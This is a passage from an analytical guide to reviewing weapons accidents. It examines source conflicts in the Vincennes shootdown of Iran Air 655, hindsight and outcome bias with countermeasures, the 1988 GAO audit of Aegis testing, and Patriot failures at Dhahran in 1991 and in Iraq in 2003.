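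But scenario fulfilment doesn't fit the timing well. The crew had called the aircraft an F-14 since 06:50, but Rogers kept receiving correct altitudes for more than three minutes afterwards. In the recorded radio warnings, operators gave its altitude as 7,000 feet, then 9,000, then 10,000, so they were reporting a climb even though they believed the aircraft was a fighter. Rising stress might explain why the distortion started only at 15 miles, but that is a guess. Ding notes in *Machine Failing* that later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

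According to Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, whose explanation Ding reports, the crew looked up the wrong aircraft. After the airliner's number changed from 4474 to 4131, Aegis matched the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have read the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which was in fact descending.

The tapes support part of this. At 06:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, transmitted the number 4474 for a friendly aircraft at least 100 miles away, and a minute later an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, although Flight 655 was doing about 380, so someone may well have read the wrong track. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up, reasoning that no second aircraft had carried the number 4131.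 But Dotterway's account depends on a second aircraft carrying 4474, so Fogarty's reasoning does not rule it out.

Her explanation works less well for the coordinator, who reported the descent. He remembered the change of number, and he used the new one in a radio recording from 06:50. Aegis also dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, and the false reports began then or later. The mix-up could explain the wrong speed, and perhaps one operator's memory of an earlier descent between 25 and 20 miles, but probably not the coordinator's report.

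Fogarty also raises the simpler possibility that the coordinator read the range as the altitude, or called out only the range and his listeners took it for altitude. The range was falling throughout. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who reviewed the report, wrote that the coordinator had described the aircraft as losing 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who mistook miles of range for thousands of feet of altitude would get exactly this rate. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the tapes show it above 12,000 feet at that distance.

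Several operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the figure also appeared in the ship's report. Misreading the range would not produce this figure, but the airliner passed through about 7,800 feet while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Fogarty concluded that one air controller had remembered this later reading as an earlier one, and the others may have done the same.

Jaffe had argued with his boss that Aegis should show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without that display, operators had to compare two altitude readings in their heads or on paper to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. This helps to explain why nobody corrected the false report, though not where it came from. Crowe evidently saw the problem too, since he suggested that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

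Crist put more blame on the air-warfare adviser, who passed the report to Rogers without checking the small screen in front of him. Crist thought a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. A single reading of 12,000 feet can't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, though it would have contradicted a report of an aircraft diving low towards the ship. An indicator on that screen might not have helped, because the adviser relied on what he heard.

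Misreading the range fits the coordinator's own figures better than the other explanations do. The crew's expectation of an attack could explain why others accepted what he said, and they may have missed the contradiction because the large screens did not display a trend. Without a recording of the internal circuit, the case file should list the misreading as probable.

### How the author shapes a report

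Ding argues that the official report directed attention to the ship and away from the people who designed its equipment. He says the report is 153 pages long, and he counted over 70 references to Rogers, nearly 20 to the operators' experience, nine to time pressure or technical complexity, and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

The figure for Rogers is weak evidence. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described a 70-page report, and Fogarty's text runs to 71 pages. The 153 pages match the length of a file listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*. A public copy of the report contains the text twice, in versions with different passages blacked out, which probably explains the extra length. Anyone who searches such a file for a name will count many passages twice. About 30 of the mentions of Rogers are only page references to his testimony. Even a fair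 report would also mention him often, because he was the captain who decided to fire.

The count of zero for RCA is stronger evidence, because counting a passage twice can't hide a mention. But Fogarty did examine the design. He asked the Navy to reconsider whether the large screens should show altitude and to find a way to make the IFF unit follow a selected aircraft. The zero shows only that he did not connect these features with the company that built them.

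The way Fogarty set up the inquiry is better evidence for Ding's argument. He wrote that it focused on what information Rogers had and whether it was valid. The four parties he designated were the task force commander, Rogers and two of Rogers's officers. The head of an Aegis programme office led the technical team that analysed the tapes, and Fogarty concluded that the system's performance was "excellent". The team may well have been right about the radar, but people responsible for a system are not independent judges of its displays.

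Senior officers also disagreed about how to interpret the same recordings. Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one item would have settled the matter, because so much else was uncertain and Rogers had so little time left. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. A case file should attribute each judgement to the officer who made it, because an entry that begins "the official report found" would hide the disagreement.

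### Errors in retelling

The first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving, outside its normal air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Vincennes had reported 445 knots (512 miles per hour), so his figure probably came from the ship. A reviewer who found the same speed in both the ship's message and the Pentagon's statement could easily mistake them for independent sources.

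Even careful scholars can get an accident's timeline wrong. Ding writes that four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Crist puts that interval at seven minutes and five seconds, with about four minutes between Rogers learning of a possible threat and the decision. The difference matters because Ding uses the short interval as evidence that the system was tightly coupled. Rogers did have very little time, but his operators had several minutes to notice that the aircraft was climbing.

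*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a recent paper on automation bias, makes a more serious error. It says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. The paper uses the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. It cites an earlier publication by Kahn for the claim, not the Fogarty report.

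The Department of Defense report contradicts them. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Operators supplied both labels on the track, first "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The steady climb and the absence of a Mode II reply should have raised doubts, and Aegis held accurate evidence of both. But it never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew could not have rejected that identification.

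If the case illustrates either bias, automation bias fits better. The crew trusted one reading from the IFF unit even though a second query failed to repeat it and the main system had never shown it. The error in describing the case does not affect the experiment that Kahn and colleagues report, which compared how 236 West Point cadets and members of the public responded to advice on identifying targets. But it would mislead someone writing requirements. If Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner, it would make sense to require crews to justify overriding it. What happened suggests a different requirement, which is to display altitude, and whether it is rising or falling, where the senior officers are looking.

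### Recording disagreement and redactions

When sources conflict, the reviewer should keep each version and say what would settle the question. An entry might look like this:

The records do not establish when Rogers first heard that the aircraft was descending. Crowe places it 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The coordinator places it when the aircraft was about 11 miles away, with no change in altitude between 15 and 11 miles. Rogers lists the descent among his reasons for firing, which implies that he heard of it before he decided. According to the tapes, the firing key was turned at 06:54:05, and the aircraft was at 10 miles when the first missile left at 06:54:22. A recording of the internal circuit would settle the question.

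Comparing the coordinator's memory with the tapes raises doubt about whether he reported the descent before Rogers decided to fire. At about 380 knots, the airliner covered a mile every nine or ten seconds, so it would have reached 11 miles at about 06:54:12, after Rogers had turned the key. If the coordinator remembered the distance correctly, his report came too late to influence the decision. Crowe and Rogers both put the report earlier, and the coordinator's memory could easily be wrong by a mile or two. But a reviewer who wrote only that the crew reported a descent and the captain then fired would be treating a disputed sequence as fact.

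Redactions need the same care, because officials may black out different passages each time they release a document. In the 1988 release of the Department of Defense report, they removed the name of the missile whose range Rogers had to stay outside. A later release names it as the Maverick but omits a paragraph that is legible in the 1988 version and matters more for accountability. In that paragraph, Crowe recommends dropping an administrative censure that Crist had given an officer. Crowe argued that the officer's performance was not culpable, and that a letter of censure is meant to be private, which was hardly possible with so much public attention. The Secretary of Defense then ordered the censure withdrawn. A reviewer who read only the later release could miss that an officer had briefly been censured and that his superiors had reversed the decision.

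Officials also blacked out most of the crew's names. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a commander whom the Pentagon faulted for not adequately verifying what he told Rogers. This matches Crist's criticism of the air-warfare adviser. The reviewer can note the match, citing the newspaper, but should mark it as an inference. For most engineering requirements, the officer's role is enough without his name.

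The file should also list missing evidence. Fogarty asked Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder and access to the wreckage, but had neither when he wrote his report. The ship's tapes, the testimony from the Sides and US intelligence all support the finding that the airliner was climbing. It is much less certain what its pilots heard over the radio, and Fogarty could say only that they were "probably" not monitoring the distress frequency.

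## Hindsight bias and how to limit it

Readers of an accident case study know how the accident ended, but the people involved did not know this when they made their decisions. This difference can lead to two separate biases. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning what happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

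Suppose the commander of a missile battery has one minute to deal with a fast track that has not answered IFF. From what she can see, there is a 90% chance that it is an incoming missile and a 10% chance that it is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. She fires, and the track turns out to be a friendly aircraft. A reviewer with hindsight bias will think the chance of a friendly aircraft was more like 40%, and that she should have realised this. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept the 10% but still rate her decision lower than if the same shot had destroyed a missile. A reviewer can have both biases, and proving to him that the chance was 10% would correct only the hindsight bias.

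### What the experiments found

The classic study of hindsight bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave five groups of students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told each of four groups that a different outcome was the real one, and didn't tell the fifth group which had happened. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been. People who were given an outcome rated it as more likely than the fifth group did, even when it was false, and the outcome they were given also affected which facts they saw as relevant. Most did not notice that it had influenced them. In two further experiments, participants overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome, and what other people had known without it.

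The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. In a 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies, Guilbault and colleagues put it at 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found an effect of similar size in 1991, a correlation of 0.17.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants in its first study. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. The bias can also vary with the kind of judgement. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants who had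 learned an outcome remembered their earlier expectations as closer to it than they had been. But they also rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand, which is the reverse of hindsight bias. Accountability depends on judgements of foreseeability, so a reviewer should check for hindsight bias as a likely problem rather than correct for it by a fixed amount.

To study outcome bias separately, researchers have to hold the probabilities fixed. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all matched pairs of cases, students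 rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. When the researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should have counted, seven said it should not, although all seven had shown the bias.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than they did. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have inside knowledge. In one case, a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

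Military officers also judge decisions by their outcomes. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, had officers in the Israel Defense Forces evaluate four versions of one military decision. The decision-maker either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them to do what the situation required, and each choice either succeeded or failed. The officers considered successful decisions more justified and better made than otherwise identical decisions that failed. These officers resemble the members of a military inquiry much more closely than students do, but they were judging short written cases, and an investigator who spends months on the evidence might do better or worse.

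The most relevant experiment for a weapons review tested how people judge precautions. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. One group heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should pay an operator to watch the bridge in winter in case of a flood. Two other groups heard a trial with the same background evidence, except that the city had not hired anyone and a flood had damaged a bakery. They decided whether the city had been negligent. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the students judging in foresight wanted to hire the operator, and 56.9% of those judging in hindsight said the city should have done so. These percentages are consistent with 6 of 25 students and 29 of 51.

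A modest bias can change many verdicts because of the rule that the students applied. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose an operator costs $100,000 and a flood would cost $1 million. The city should then hire the operator if the chance of a flood is above 10%. Someone who would have said 8% beforehand and says 12% afterwards has moved by only four points, but has gone from approving the city's decision to calling it negligent.

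### Where the biases enter a review

Outcomes affect a multi-case review before it starts, because they determine which decisions are documented in detail. As Baron and Hershey note, we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policy decisions that turn out well. If 100 battery commanders took the 90% shot described above, about 90 would hit a missile, and their decisions might leave little more than a log entry. The other ten or so would each lead to an inquiry. A reviewer who chose cases from those inquiries would see the same decision go wrong every time.

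The reviewer then looks for warnings in each file. Fischhoff's participants changed their minds about which facts mattered once they were told an outcome, and reviewers can do the same. In the Vincennes case, the airliner's late departure seemed suspicious at the time, while its steady climb got too little attention. A reader who knows that it was an airliner will tend to dismiss the delay and see the climb as decisive. Before calling a cue a warning, the reviewer should ask how often it appeared when nothing was wrong.

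Reviewers also have to decide which acts were errors. The captain of the McCain had grown used to steering in a backup mode before the collision. If this was an error, it was also an error on the days when the ship came to no harm. A reviewer who criticises this captain, but would not criticise another who did the same thing without an accident, is judging by the outcome.

The reviewer must then propose fixes, and a fix looks obvious when there is only one known failure to prevent. When Matt Jaffe argued in the 1970s that Aegis should show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, nobody knew that a crew would one day report a climbing airliner as descending. He may well have had the better argument even then, but the fact that the indicator might have helped in 1988 is not enough to show this. A reviewer would need to know what else engineers wanted to put on the screens and what reasons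 they gave at the time for leaving the indicator out.

Comparing several accidents does not remove these errors. Random mistakes tend to average out over many cases, but hindsight bias usually skews judgments of every case in the same direction. If a reviewer finds that crews ignored obvious warnings in five accidents out of five, the crews may really have done so, or the warnings may look obvious only because the reviewer knew all five outcomes.

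### When the outcome is legitimate evidence

People who want to prevent accidents have good reason to consider the fact that one happened. An accident can reveal a hazard that nobody knew about, or show that a known one is more common than engineers thought. Baron and Hershey accept this, and compare it to drawing cards from a deck when you don't know how many are red, where you learn something about the rest of the deck from each card.

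A hypothetical example shows how much a single accident can teach. Suppose engineers are unsure how often a radar creates false missile tracks. They think it equally likely that the rate is 1 in 100 engagements or 1 in 10,000. In the first 100 engagements, there is exactly one false track. The probability of this is about 37% if the higher rate is true and about 1% if the lower one is. The engineers should therefore raise their confidence in the higher rate from 50% to

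0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.01) = 97%.

Designers who are now 97% confident that false tracks are common should design the weapon on that assumption, and it would be foolish to keep the earlier estimate of 50% out of fairness to the people who built the radar. But nobody could have been 97% confident before the accident. An inquiry into whether the engineers were careless has to ask what they should have done at 50%, and whether they could have learned more by testing.

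The same fact can therefore support a new requirement without supporting blame. Hindsight bias affects the two parts of accountability differently. A person has a duty to explain a decision whether or not he could have foreseen the result, but whether he should bear consequences usually depends on what he could have foreseen. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that American negligence law likewise requires courts to judge defendants by what they knew before the injury. A reviewer who confuses the duty to explain with liability for consequences may recommend punishing someone for lacking information that only the accident provided.

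An outcome can also be legitimate evidence about the decision. If we don't know what an officer knew, a bad result makes it somewhat more likely that he ignored a serious risk. Baron and Hershey add that judging by outcomes makes most sense when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew, as witnesses before a military inquiry sometimes do. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for handling such evidence inconsistently. But the inference is weak when good records exist. If a log shows exactly what was on an officer's screen, the reviewer has little need to guess it from the result, which is a good reason to make weapons keep such logs.

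Concern about hindsight can also become an excuse. *Recommendations*, a chapter from a handbook on incident investigation, describes a friendly-fire accident at the Udairi Range in Kuwait, where pilots had trouble telling observation posts from targets. US Central Command's investigators found four documented incidents in the previous eight months. Range staff had responded with changes that included altering the target and building a tower with a white roof and a red cross, but the posts were still hard to see. Given the documented incidents, an official there couldn't fairly say that the danger was clear only in hindsight. It would take more evidence to show that the official should have known the changes were inadequate.

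Hindsight bias does some harm even when the aim is prevention. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a failure to realise how much an event has taught us. People who think they could have predicted the last accident will be too confident that they can predict the next one. In a weapons review, they may therefore write narrow requirements against failures they have already seen and neglect general protections, such as time for an operator to intervene.

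### Warnings, blind reviewers and other countermeasures

The easiest countermeasure is to tell reviewers about the bias and ask them to resist it, but there is little evidence that this works. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, the judge explained the influence of hindsight to one of the two hindsight groups and asked them to consider alternative outcomes. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other group's. Earlier researchers they cite had tried urging people to work harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers and warning them about the effect, all without success.

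Some newer work is more encouraging. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome first gave it an average probability of 59%. When they were then asked to judge as if in foresight, the average fell to 49%, about the same as for people who were asked the foresight question first. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, also considers an instruction to jurors promising. So a direct request may help with a simple estimate, and it is easy to make. Kamin and Rachlinski had 76 students in three groups, so they could easily have missed a small benefit, but a small benefit would not be enough to protect someone's career.

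Hiding the outcome from reviewers should work much better, since people can't be biased by something they don't know. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors judge a defendant's conduct before learning what happened. They say that this may be the only way to eliminate the bias completely, but that it would be very hard in practice because jurors can guess from the trial itself that there was an accident.

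A weapons review has the same problem, but it can hide the outcome more easily than a court can. For each decision, one person prepares a file that stops just before the weapon fired and leaves out names, dates and places. The files should include engagements that went well, so that reviewers can't assume every track was friendly. Officers who have not worked on the cases then estimate the probability that each target was hostile and say what they would have done. If a second group of officers gets the same files with the outcomes added, the difference between the two groups' answers measures the bias. If, for example, 3 of 12 officers would have held fire without knowing the outcome, but 9 of 12 who know it say the crew should have, the review can't fairly describe holding fire as the obvious choice.

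This method has two weaknesses. Officers will recognise a famous case such as the Vincennes from a few details, even without the names. Also, whoever prepares the files knows the outcomes and may include the facts that now look important while leaving out the clutter. The preparer would do better to follow a fixed rule, such as including everything on a given display in the last three minutes.

Reviewers who know the outcome can list other outcomes that were possible. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier experiments in which this reduced hindsight bias without eliminating it, although it was also part of the instruction that failed in their own study. The jurors in that study only had to think about alternatives, whereas a reviewer can be required to write them down, with the evidence that supported each one at the time. In the battery commander's case, the list would include a missile, a false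 track, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and the reviewer would note which of her readings fitted each. Writing such a list plausibly works better than being told to keep an open mind, but Kamin and Rachlinski's study did not test this.

*Recommendations*, the handbook chapter, advises investigators to record the possible causes they rejected and why. Otherwise, a later reader can't tell whether they dismissed a factor or never considered it. For example, a reviewer who blames a display should say why poor training does not explain the accident equally well.

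Reviewers can also reconstruct what each person could see. Baron and Hershey distinguish between information known only to the decision-maker, information known only to the person judging the decision, and information known to both. Reviewers can make a table with these three columns for each decision, then judge the decision using only the information that the decision-maker had. On the Vincennes, the recorded altitudes would go in different columns for an operator who had selected the airliner's track and an officer looking at the large screens, which did not show live altitude. CAST, a method for analysing single accidents, has rules with a similar purpose.

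None of the experiments described here tested whether such a table reduces bias. It is still useful because it makes the reviewer cite evidence for each claim that someone "should have known". But it can't show how noticeable a piece of information was. An altitude that is easy to find in a transcript may have been one of dozens of numbers an operator had to attend to.

### The Aegis audit of 1988

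Records made before an accident are valuable because the people who made them did not know what would happen. Ding uses this argument in *Machine Failing* to support his account of the Vincennes. *Weapons Testing*, a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit of how the Pentagon tested six weapon systems, including Aegis, was published on 26 July 1988, about three weeks after the shootdown. But GAO staff had done all the fieldwork between September 1987 and March 1988, which Ding argues limits the risk that hindsight bias shaped the audit's conclusions.

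The auditors also chose Aegis without knowing about the accident. Four members of Congress had requested the audit in June 1987. Ten weapons met GAO's criteria, and it chose six of them based on how recent they were and how many missions they shared. GAO asked the same questions about each, so the audit was itself a multi-case analysis with a published selection rule.

The most relevant findings are about tests at sea on cruisers of the same class as the Vincennes. The crews had to detect and shoot down drones that stood in for enemy weapons, but they had several clues about what was coming:

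- Before each test that involved jamming or decoys, aircraft dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and left the area, which showed the crew when and where to look.
- Crews received intelligence notices before the tests.
- They could also see notices that gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and the type of aircraft that would launch the drone.
- Safety rules and the shape of the test range meant that drones could come only from a predictable direction.

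GAO concluded that the crews could predict the general direction, timing and type of the threats. Navy testers told GAO that it took no "mental magician" to know where the drones would come from, but argued that this predictability did not matter because Aegis could operate fully automatically. GAO found that the lack of stress had biased the results in favour of Aegis and left its performance in more realistic conditions unknown.

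This evidence predates the shootdown, so neither the testers who said that crews could predict the attacks nor the auditors who recorded their answers were trying to explain the deaths of 290 people. A reviewer can safely conclude that by March 1988 the Navy's testers knew their tests involved little surprise. This would be much harder to establish from interviews held after the shootdown, when everyone involved had a reason to remember things differently.

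The dates do less to rule out hindsight bias in the report's wording. GAO changed a draft after informal comments from the Pentagon's testing office, and the published version doesn't show when it made each change, so some of the editing could have taken place after 3 July, though there is no sign that the shootdown affected it. *Weapons Testing* (Chelimsky, 1988), the audit director's statement to a House panel that September, presents the same tallies of problems. But a draft from before July would be better evidence, and a reviewer who relies on a particular phrase should ask GAO for one.

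A larger problem is that Ding chose the document because he already knew about the accident. Time did something similar in 1988 when its summary singled out Aegis, among the six systems, as the one that "U.S. vessels in the Persian Gulf" were using. If a Tomahawk missile had hit the wrong building that July, writers would probably have quoted the pages on Tomahawk, where GAO reports that the Navy tested the missile only on routes and scenes already known to work. The auditors found that tests had put too little stress on personnel in five of the six systems, so that flaw alone can't explain why the accident involved Aegis.

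GAO did not predict this kind of accident either. In the unclassified pages on Aegis, its auditors discuss whether the system could shoot down attackers, but not whether crews could tell an airliner from a fighter. If an Aegis cruiser had instead failed to stop a missile, the same findings would have looked even more like a warning. Because the findings fit both kinds of failure, they can't have given anyone much reason to expect either one in particular.

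Hindsight can also make a document seem more relevant than it is. Ding lists several limitations of the tests at the land-based site in Moorestown, New Jersey, including differences between the equipment tested and the final version. In the audit, those differences concern the radar for a new destroyer, the DDG-51, which would not go to sea until 1990. The Vincennes, which shot down Flight 655, carried an earlier version of the radar, so those differences are not evidence about that ship. The audit's findings about predictable drones do apply to the Vincennes's class, so Ding's general point still holds.

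The audit's publication date also matters for accountability. The audit came out after the shootdown, so it would be unfair to ask Captain Rogers, or most of the officials who decided where to send his ship, why they ignored it. But an inquiry could reasonably ask the testers why they accepted such predictable tests, and whether they told the fleet how little the results showed about how crews perform when surprised. These questions would be reasonable even if better tests would not have prevented the shootdown.

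Reviewers are less likely to choose documents in hindsight if they decide what to search for before they start. For example, they could collect every audit and test report on each weapon from the five years before its accident, and do the same for similar weapons that had no accident. They should then record all the serious concerns in those documents, including those that never led to an accident. If the Aegis file contained 40 concerns and only one resembled the accident, the reviewer would have to explain why anyone should have acted on that one first.

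## Tracing an accident back to design decisions

A reviewer with a reliable timeline can work backwards from the last act before the accident, such as a captain turning a firing key, to earlier decisions about operation, training, testing, design and purchase. For each decision, the reviewer records who made it, what else that person could have done at the time, and whether the alternative would have changed the outcome.

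### A simple case: Dhahran, 1991

An Iraqi Scud killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The Patriot battery guarding the air base never fired at it because, according to the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer was searching the wrong area. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and filtered out everything outside that area, called the range gate. The computer based this prediction on the missile's speed and the time, but it used the wrong time.

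The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, works out that the computer was really multiplying by

0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰).

Every time therefore came out too small by one part in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. After 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, the error was

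360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds.

At 3,750 miles per hour, the General Accounting Office's figure for a Scud, a missile covers about 575 metres in that time. The agency's table lists a shift of 687 metres, which implies a faster missile. The conclusion is the same for both figures, because the table also shows that a shift of 137 metres, reached after 20 hours, was enough to lose the target.

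The rounding error became harmful when programmers corrected it in only part of the software. Skeel points out that tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same proportion, the interval is wrong by only 0.0001%, which is harmless. Programmers who adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate conversion routine, but they did not use it everywhere it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.34 seconds in the result. A reviewer who stopped at the 24-bit registers would blame designers from the 1970s for an error that was harmless until the later change. Skeel does not say who told him about the routine, so the reviewer should look for the modification records.

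The Army had a fix before the attack. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after the system had run for eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Ding blames the delay on specialists' doubts that crews would run the computer for so long, but Army officials told the General Accounting Office that arranging transport in a war took time.

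The officials' doubts did affect the warning they sent. On 21 February, the office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it didn't say how long was too long. The office could easily have worked this out, because a shift of 20% in 8 hours means 50% in 20 hours, and at 50% the Patriot could no longer track a Scud. Turning the system off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

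| Decision | Alternative at the time | Would the battery have tracked the Scud? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew ran the battery for over 100 hours | Reboot it | Yes, but nobody had told them about the 20-hour limit |
| The project office sent a vague warning | State the limit | Very probably, if the crew received the message and followed it |
| The Army took ten days to deliver the fix | Deliver it faster | Yes, if the crew had installed it by 25 February |
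| Programmers added the better routine in only some places | Add it everywhere | Yes, if Skeel is right |
| Designers chose 24-bit registers | Choose longer ones | Yes, but they had little reason to, because the Army expected the Patriot to run for only a few hours at one site |

The vague wording of the warning is the most useful decision to examine. An identifiable office wrote it, already had the data it needed, and could have corrected it with almost no effort. The warning also went out early enough to act on, since a battery that had run for just over 100 hours on 25 February must have started at about the time it was sent. But the table shows only that the battery could have tracked the Scud. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a reviewer can't say that a better warning would have saved the 28 soldiers.

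The Patriot also had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, which is how the Army learned of the problem.

### The three incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the first, which is the best documented. Late on 22 March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's display had shown the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the track by identification friend or foe (IFF), got no reply and fired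 in self-defence.

The RAF board named eight contributing factors, and for several of them it indicated how much difference a change would have made:

- An encrypted IFF reply "would have prevented" the engagement. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- If the crew had waited, the Patriot would "probably" have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system.
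- With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been "more likely" to recognise a friendly aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery.
- If planners had considered where the Patriots were, the Tornado "might" have taken a different route.

The board also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, by which it means the battery was working apart from its headquarters. A reviewer who searched accident reports for "autonomous" could wrongly record the Tornado accident as evidence about autonomous weapons.

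The board says the crew had about one minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the Patriot to its users, says they had less than ten seconds. Neither explains what moment the time is counted from. A crew might manage to call a neighbouring battery in a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the label on the screen.

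In the second incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. Ding dates this to two days after the Tornado incident, while The National Interest's *Fact* dates it to one day after. Patriot radars had locked on to allied aircraft so often that some aircrews had dropped chaff, manoeuvred to escape and called radar aircraft for help. Ding quotes a pilot who complained that "we had no idea where the Patriots were".

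The third incident came about a week later, when a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley (2017) gives a detailed account in *Patriot Wars*. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to double-check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker detected the F/A-18 while searching for the reported missile.

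Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report that gives a very different account, in which the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If this account is right, the operator may have shown automation bias, and the Patriot was semi-autonomous for that shot. If Hawley is right, nobody knowingly approved the launch, and the main problem was that an order to prepare had become an order to fire. The Army's inquiry reports are classified, so the case file should keep both accounts.

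### Two of 11 or three of 12?

Ding writes that the three incidents made up 25% of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war, citing only Scharre's book *Army of None*. The figure is wrong if an engagement means that a Patriot fired. In its summary report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counts nine engagements of Iraqi missiles and two firings at friendly aircraft. Hawley gives the same total, so the share is 2 ÷ 11, or 18%. Getting three out of 12 requires adding the F-16 incident to both numbers, although the Patriot was the target in that incident.

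Even the correct percentage can mislead, because it depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Iraq had launched 90 and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been 2 of 92 engagements, or about 2%. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one in 20,500. A commander can use the percentage of mistaken engagements to judge how far to trust a launch, while a pilot can use the rate per sortie to judge how dangerous the Patriots were. Both rates are imprecise because they rest on only two events. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 170,000.

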